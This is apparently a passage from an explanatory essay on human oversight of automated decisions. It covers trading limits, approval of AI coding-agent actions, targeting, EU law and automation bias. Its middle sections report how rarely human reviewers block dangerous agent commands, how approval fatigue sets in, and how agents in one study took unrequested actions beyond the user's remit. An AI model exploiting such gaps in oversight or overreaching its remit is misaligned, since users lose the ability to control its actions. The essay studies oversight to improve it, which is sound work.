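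When there are too few people to check every action properly, checking fewer may catch more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, eventually missing 80%. When that number was 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue. Also, about two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

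### Limits and halts in automated trading

Trading software can send an order in a tiny fraction of a second, so people control it mainly by setting limits beforehand. A firm can cap the size of each order and the total position its software may build up. Exchanges pause trading automatically when prices move too far. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading in a major American futures contract paused automatically for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

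These controls work only if they can stop the software. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, Knight's staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that kept trading after it had filled them. Knight's system made over four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

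People had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the trouble started, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight also had a screen that showed its positions, but it gave no automatic alerts, so people had to notice a problem themselves.

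Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second.

Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the software was still trading. A kill switch would have let them stop first and work out the cause later. This is a sensible rule wherever stopping is fairly safe, as it is for a trading program or a benefits program, but not for a car in a motorway lane. The harm a fast system can do before it stops is roughly

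decisions per minute × average harm per decision × minutes until it stops.

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million even if a supervisor had recognised the fault and stopped trading within five minutes. An automatic limit stops trading sooner, but somebody has to choose its level. If it is too strict, it will stop the system on ordinary busy days, and staff may start overriding it out of habit.

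### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running commands and editing files. Some coding agents ask the user's permission before each action that might do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Approving so many could be reasonable, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

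Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a catch trial with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain that decline, but unlike in Turan's simulation, testers failed to block most of the commands even at the start.

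Adding the human reviewers to the automated check would have helped very little. They blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits when customers let it work for longer. Its testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, though one customer, Gusto, found that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Still, people would have to be several times more careful with their own code to match the automated check.

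Developers' own accounts are similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved some type of action without close review. Code review alone can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

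Some experienced users may supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many problems users missed.

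In interviews, developers describe combining several methods of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) found that 17 experienced developers set restrictions beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. It warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be tired of being asked.

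### Better displays and rules set in advance

New displays have so far made checking faster but not clearly more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built one that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes another display that helped eight people answer some questions about an agent's work roughly a minute faster. Such tools reduce t in the capacity formula, so the same staff can check more, but they don't help if people become confident too soon.

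Another proposal, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), is for the agent to finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets people judge related actions as a whole. But it is suitable only for changes the user can undo, since the agent makes them before the user sees them.

Users could also set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided whether to allow each action blocked about 60% of those seven. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information blocked only about 40%.

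The rules did worse mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Some of these were probably welcome, such as a phone call to confirm a flight. But the experiment shows that offering people advance limits is not enough if they postpone the decision until the agent asks. Knight did set a limit, but it failed because the firm had not connected it to anything.

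*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use a computer. The supervision method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they could correct them. This is some evidence in favour of restricting what an agent can do rather than relying on someone to spot its mistakes.

### A thousand targets in a day

The same question arises in military targeting, where far more is at stake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike, on a school in Minab, killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says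 there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't prove that nobody checked them. If a proper check took two hours, about 83 people working at a time could have kept up, and a large military has that many. Planners could also have checked some targets before the war began. But even a slow, careful check fails if the reviewer relies on the same outdated record as the system, so the reviewer needs a current source of information as well as enough time to use it.

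### Which strategies still work?

The first strategy that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, using a less reliable system, does not help at this speed. An officer with 30 seconds per claim may know that the program makes many mistakes and still have no time to find them, so the extra errors would reach claimants.

If a system is too fast for people to check, it must outperform them before it is used, because nobody will correct most of its errors. Its speed makes testing easier, since it can produce thousands of test decisions quickly. But it also needs automatic limits, because a trading program could outperform human traders for years and then nearly ruin its owner in 45 minutes.

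Partial automation also works if people receive no more cases than they can check. Five officers who spend ten minutes on each claim can check 30 an hour, or 5% of the 600 that the program decides. For AI agents, the share that most needs checking may be small. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. At that rate, a group of agents that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take about eight irreversible ones, and one person could spend over seven minutes checking each. However, an AI model made these classifications, and several reversible actions can still do lasting harm together.

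People can also review the slower parts of the work, such as plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may be rejecting plans out of preference rather than because they found mistakes, but they are evidently paying attention. Claude Code can still run a bad command after a person approves a good plan, so someone or something must also check its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

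### Is a limit set in advance a form of control?

A supervisor who sets limits and reviews samples afterwards never sees most of the decisions. This is arguably still meaningful control, because neither Zerilli and colleagues nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a person to approve each decision. At Knight, people watching a screen failed to stop the trading software in time, but the firm could have stopped it if it had connected its limit to the trading system.

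*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts a classification that counts both limits set in advance and later review as oversight. On this view, a person who approves every output as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Gaube and colleagues also count reviewing aggregate results as oversight, if it leads someone to retrain or redesign the system.

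Reviewing samples gives people control only if somebody acts on what the reviewers find, which is easy to neglect. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Changes to the software made the work more interesting, but the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

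The argument against such limits is that they control the total amount of harm but not who suffers it. An agency might stop its program whenever refusals rise 20% above normal. That would not protect a claimant whom the program wrongly refuses on an ordinary day, and a reviewer who finds the mistake a month later may be too late to prevent an eviction. People can also set limits only on what they have thought to measure. A cap on refusals would not reveal that the program had started refusing the wrong people at the usual rate.

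Both arguments are right about different kinds of harm. Advance limits can give a trading firm meaningful control, because its losses are sums of money that it can cap and decide to risk. They give a benefits agency less control, though the agency can gain some by delaying the effect of its decisions. If a program refuses 10,000 claims overnight, the agency can hold the letters for a day while officers check 60 of the refusals. If 500 of the refusals are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors. If only ten are wrong, the chance is about 6%, so those claimants will probably have to rely on an appeal.

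Nobody can reverse a missile strike or help the people it killed by reviewing a sample afterwards, so someone has to check each target before the strike, using current information. By the capacity formula, n people who each need t minutes per target can properly check at most 60 × n / t targets an hour. A military that wants meaningful control over each strike has to stay within that rate, however many targets its software can find.

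## What do laws require of human reviewers, and who is blamed when they fail?

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, but few require anyone to check whether that person can tell when the machine is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and documents about American risk-assessment tools, and found three approaches among them.

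Twenty of the policies, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made entirely by machine. Fourteen state that people must be free to depart from the machine's recommendation. For example, Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk assessment tool, told its customers to encourage staff to override a risk score when their professional judgment differed. The other seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful". None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must have the authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

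### Why Green thinks these rules fail

Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues that reviewers cannot do what any of these approaches expects. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to criticise. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes nothing. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone sign each output. Twelve of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but the person harmed has to discover the mistake and complain.

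Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites cases where they did not. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Several studies also found that judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

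The requirements for "meaningful" review don't solve this. Giving reviewers authority to disagree leads to more overrides, but not necessarily better ones. In one experiment, showing people how a model works made them worse at noticing its errors. An algorithm can also change a reviewer's decision even when the reviewer doesn't defer to it. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

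Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that human review isn't meaningful, but reviewers should usually agree with an accurate system. Suppose a benefits program is right in 98 of 100 cases, and officers override ten to show that they are exercising judgment. At most two of those overrides can be correct, so the number of errors rises from two to at least eight. A regulator can't tell from a low override rate alone whether nobody is checking or there is little to correct.

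Legal reasoning about human review can become confused, as it did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that isn't allowed to change any.

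His second criticism is that human oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can thus take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and use the reviewer to excuse its mistakes. If the reviewer rarely catches those mistakes, the public is falsely reassured.

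### Approving the tool before using it

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human review that goes with it. Some uses would be forbidden, and he thinks police facial recognition should be one of them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, meaning how well it has done in rigorous and transparent tests.

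| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

The lower left cell resembles the strategy of holding a system back until it outperforms people. The upper right cell conflicts with the strategy of using a visibly weak tool. Parole decisions require much discretion, so Green would probably keep a weak risk program out of them.

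If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would have to show that the combination improves decisions. It would first run cheap experiments with members of the public, then test the staff who would use the tool, and keep monitoring them after launch. The agency would also publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's permission.

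This would have exposed many weak arrangements, but it has drawbacks. If the program is better than the officers, claimants suffer avoidable errors while the council deliberates. A council can also approve a program that treats an unpopular group badly, because a vote reflects what people want, not whether the program is accurate. Tests before launch also miss any complacency that reviewers may develop as they get used to the tool. Green suggests tracking overrides after launch, but this would not reveal the errors that nobody noticed. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would be a better way to measure what they miss.

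### In defence of the individual reviewer

Even a properly approved program will sometimes mix up two claimants with the same name. The council that approved it cannot correct that file, so someone at the agency needs the authority to do so. This person can be useful without being very good at finding errors. A wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong payment, so an officer who overturns some correct refusals can still prevent more harm than they cause. Green acknowledges the call workers in Allegheny County, who did well, as an exception.

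A different defence of human review is that people facing a grave decision are owed a human judgement, regardless of its effect on the error rate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) borrows this idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. On this view, a machine cannot recognise the worth of the person it affects, so a human must consider the reasons that apply to that person and answer for the decision. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to trust it, but doesn't explain why a particular prisoner should stay in jail.

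This argument demands a lot of reviewers. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error is morally worse when a reviewer causes it by deferring to a machine than when a machine openly authorised to decide makes the same error. An agency whose officers sign refusals without reading them therefore can't defend the practice by appealing to human dignity.

Green replies to both defences that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust tool harder to oppose, because critics could no longer point to its mistakes. But that is a reason to ban unjust tools, and a legislature can do so while requiring human review of the others. Green doesn't want to abolish human review, but he wants regulators to assume it doesn't work until an agency shows that it does. It seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency, since it can plant errors and count how many its officers catch, which a claimant can't do.

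### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The best-known restriction on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Europe's data-protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision.

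The article applies the same restriction to a program however accurate it is, which encourages organisations to add a human reviewer even when the program outperforms every officer. Neither the article nor the guidance requires anyone to show how many errors the reviewer catches.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks scores that estimated how likely a person was to repay a loan. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score because the bank had made the decision, and the bank would not have the information to explain it.

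This shifts attention from who signs a decision to how much the machine influences it, which is an improvement. But heavy reliance on a machine doesn't always mean poor review. A bank that often overrides an excellent score for bad reasons could be further from automated decision-making than one that nearly always follows it, and still treat its customers worse.

The EDPS similarly warns in its 2025 briefing that a decision can still be automated even if a human supervises it. The briefing gives advice on designing oversight and does not interpret the law. Police in Durham, England, for example, used a program called HART to help decide whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation scheme. Officers had the final say but often followed the program's recommendations. Where staff rely heavily on such recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is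 deciding by itself and to design its oversight accordingly.

Its list also includes the assumptions that a system will hand over cases it can't deal with and that reviewers have real power. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The EDPS defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Organisations could test for this effect, although Article 22 does not require them to.

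In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. A draft compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi. The proposal was still going through the legislature in spring 2026.

### The AI Act names automation bias

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in describing what a reviewer should be able to do. The current text of its *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware"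 that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias.

Under a stricter rule, police and other users of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Either reviewer can block a match, so two reviewers who each catch 40% of false matches would together stop 64% if their mistakes were unrelated.

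Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for mentioning automation bias only in the duties of providers. Providers control the screen and the instructions, but deployers, the organisations using the system, control the workload, the training and the targets. The Act requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers also share the providers' duty on automation bias, as far as they control its causes.

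Providers may also decide that a warning in the manual is enough, although instructions alone did not prevent automation bias in the experiments described earlier. The Act therefore encourages providers to try to keep the monitor alert, but it doesn't direct them to the methods that have worked best. It also doesn't address the opposite bias. A provider anxious to comply could design a system that makes officers so suspicious that they overturn correct decisions, which would harm claimants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands.

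Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it requires this indirectly, because oversight has to be effective and nobody can know whether it is without checking. Proving a breach would still be difficult, because one wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. A court would probably need experts to examine many decisions and the conditions in which people made them. Time stamps could help by showing how long reviewers spent on each decision. ProPublica reported an average of 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna, which would be hard to defend as careful review.

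What counts as an error can also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the program invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer might reasonably decide that the selection was fair anyway, and EU discrimination law doesn't apply the provider's 80% rule. Nobody can calculate how many unfair selections the reviewer caught until people agree on which ones were unfair.

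None of these duties binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to benefits programs and other stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Union also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

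The delay gives standards writers a chance to fill the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could go further and require a test with planted errors, so that a regulator could check whether human oversight is "effective".

### Britain and Canada

Britain's data-protection regulator said in 2020 that having someone "rubber-stamp" a decision does not exempt it from Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into law. A decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

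The Act also allows organisations to fully automate more decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention. This encourages full automation with review on request. As an earlier example showed, that can be more accurate than reviewing everything, because people who receive wrong decisions are more likely to appeal. But organisations do not have to prove that a system outperforms people before they automate, or that the staff who hear complaints catch the system's errors.

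Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies. Under the 2021 version, since revised, a person had to make the final decision wherever the likely impact was "high" or "very high". This form of partial automation divided cases by how much was at stake, so officers decided the most serious cases even if a program was more accurate on them.

Canada also required agencies to assess the algorithm in advance. According to Green, several other policies did the same, but none of the 41 required agencies to test how well people and the algorithm worked together before using it. An agency could therefore comply with all 41 policies without knowing whether its reviewers had ever caught a mistake.

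### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who is unlikely to catch errors can still take the blame for them. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a collision.

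Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief also blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had chosen to use it in a largely black city, although researchers had found that such systems were less accurate on black faces.

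The detective does seem to have been careless, but blaming only them leaves the system in place for the next detective. The case also weakens the hope that people will watch a bad tool closely. This tool was obviously faulty, since it was wrong 96% of the time, and officers still made an arrest based on its match.

Fear of blame can make reviewers defer to a machine even when they don't trust it. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that tools like COMPAS were reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own risk. A judge who releases someone against the program's advice is more exposed to blame if that person commits a crime, because the judge can't point to the program's recommendation to justify the decision.

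An officer may be safest agreeing with the machine in each case, and still become the scapegoat if a series of decisions turns into a scandal. An agency strengthens the incentive to agree if it makes officers write a justification for every override but not for approvals.

### Negligence and misplaced trust

Whether a reviewer deserves blame depends partly on why they followed the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the system without looking at readily available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong kind, the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, an officer who follows a program's recommendation to refuse a claim without looking at the payslip on the desk shows the weak kind. An officer who reads the payslip, concludes that the claimant qualifies and still refuses because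 of the recommendation shows the strong kind.

They compare weak automation bias to negligence, because the officer meant no harm but should have known to take more care. They acknowledge that weak automation bias closely resembles complacency. They attribute the strong kind to the officer shifting trust from their own judgement to the machine without good reason. In that case the officer did check, but then gave up the independent judgement they were there to provide.

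The charge of negligence applies only if the reviewer could reasonably have found and understood the contrary evidence. Excessive work or poor design can make that impossible. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli military system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved many of them after a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to verify a target, automation bias did not cause the wrongful deaths, and they describe such cases as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. The same reasoning would excuse many of the Polish employment advisers, whose caseloads were too high for a proper check.

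Strong automation bias is harder to identify, because deferring to a better judge is often sensible. In one experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. Switching improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases as strong automation bias.

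That seems hasty. The pathologists could not know in advance which changes would help, and a policy of deferring can be reasonable even if it sometimes fails. If a program is right 95% of the time and an officer 90%, following the program when they disagree will usually be right, and the officer isn't biased merely because one such case goes wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however unsure of themselves people feel. This is true, but showing that trust is excessive takes a record of many cases.

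Another of their examples is more convincing. A loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income will probably repay, but follows a scoring program's high-risk rating because the program has usually been right. The officer does this despite having a specific reason to distrust the rating, knowing that the program learned from data with too few such applicants. An experiment also suggests that the label "AI" can be persuasive by itself. In a game where players had to decide whether to trust a partner, 6% of those who thought the partner very likely to let them down cooperated. This rose to 44% when they were advised to cooperate and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

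The distinction also affects which remedies might work. More time may help an officer who never looks at the payslip, but not one who reads it and then defers to the program. For the officer who defers, Jovchevski and colleagues suggest prompts to reflect on the decision and warnings that a particular output may be unreliable. They also hold institutions partly responsible for strong automation bias. Managers who tell officers every week that the program is more accurate than they are, for example, are partly to blame for the officers' excessive trust.

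### How responsible do overseers feel?

Decision support can also weaken a reviewer's own sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

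People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference, so even a small real choice seemed to preserve people's sense of responsibility. Every group held the developer about equally responsible, so people with one option did not shift their responsibility to the developer.

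The same group made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had left only the right action in the first nine emergencies. Groups with two or four options did no better than the group with six. In this experiment, the support improved safety only when it left people no choice. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. They also warn designers against adding a useless second option just to make the overseer feel responsible.

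The participants were not professionals, and no real drone crashed. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. These can differ in a moral crumple zone. An agency may discipline an officer for a wrong refusal even if the officer feels no responsibility for it because the screen offered only "approve".

Green would not excuse operators completely, but he would reduce their share of the blame if nobody could reasonably have expected them to succeed. Planted errors can be used to test what it is reasonable to expect. Suppose an officer misses a wrong refusal, and tests show that officers with the same workload and information catch only 20% of similar errors. Most of the responsibility then lies with whoever relied on the officers while knowing that figure, or without trying to find it out.
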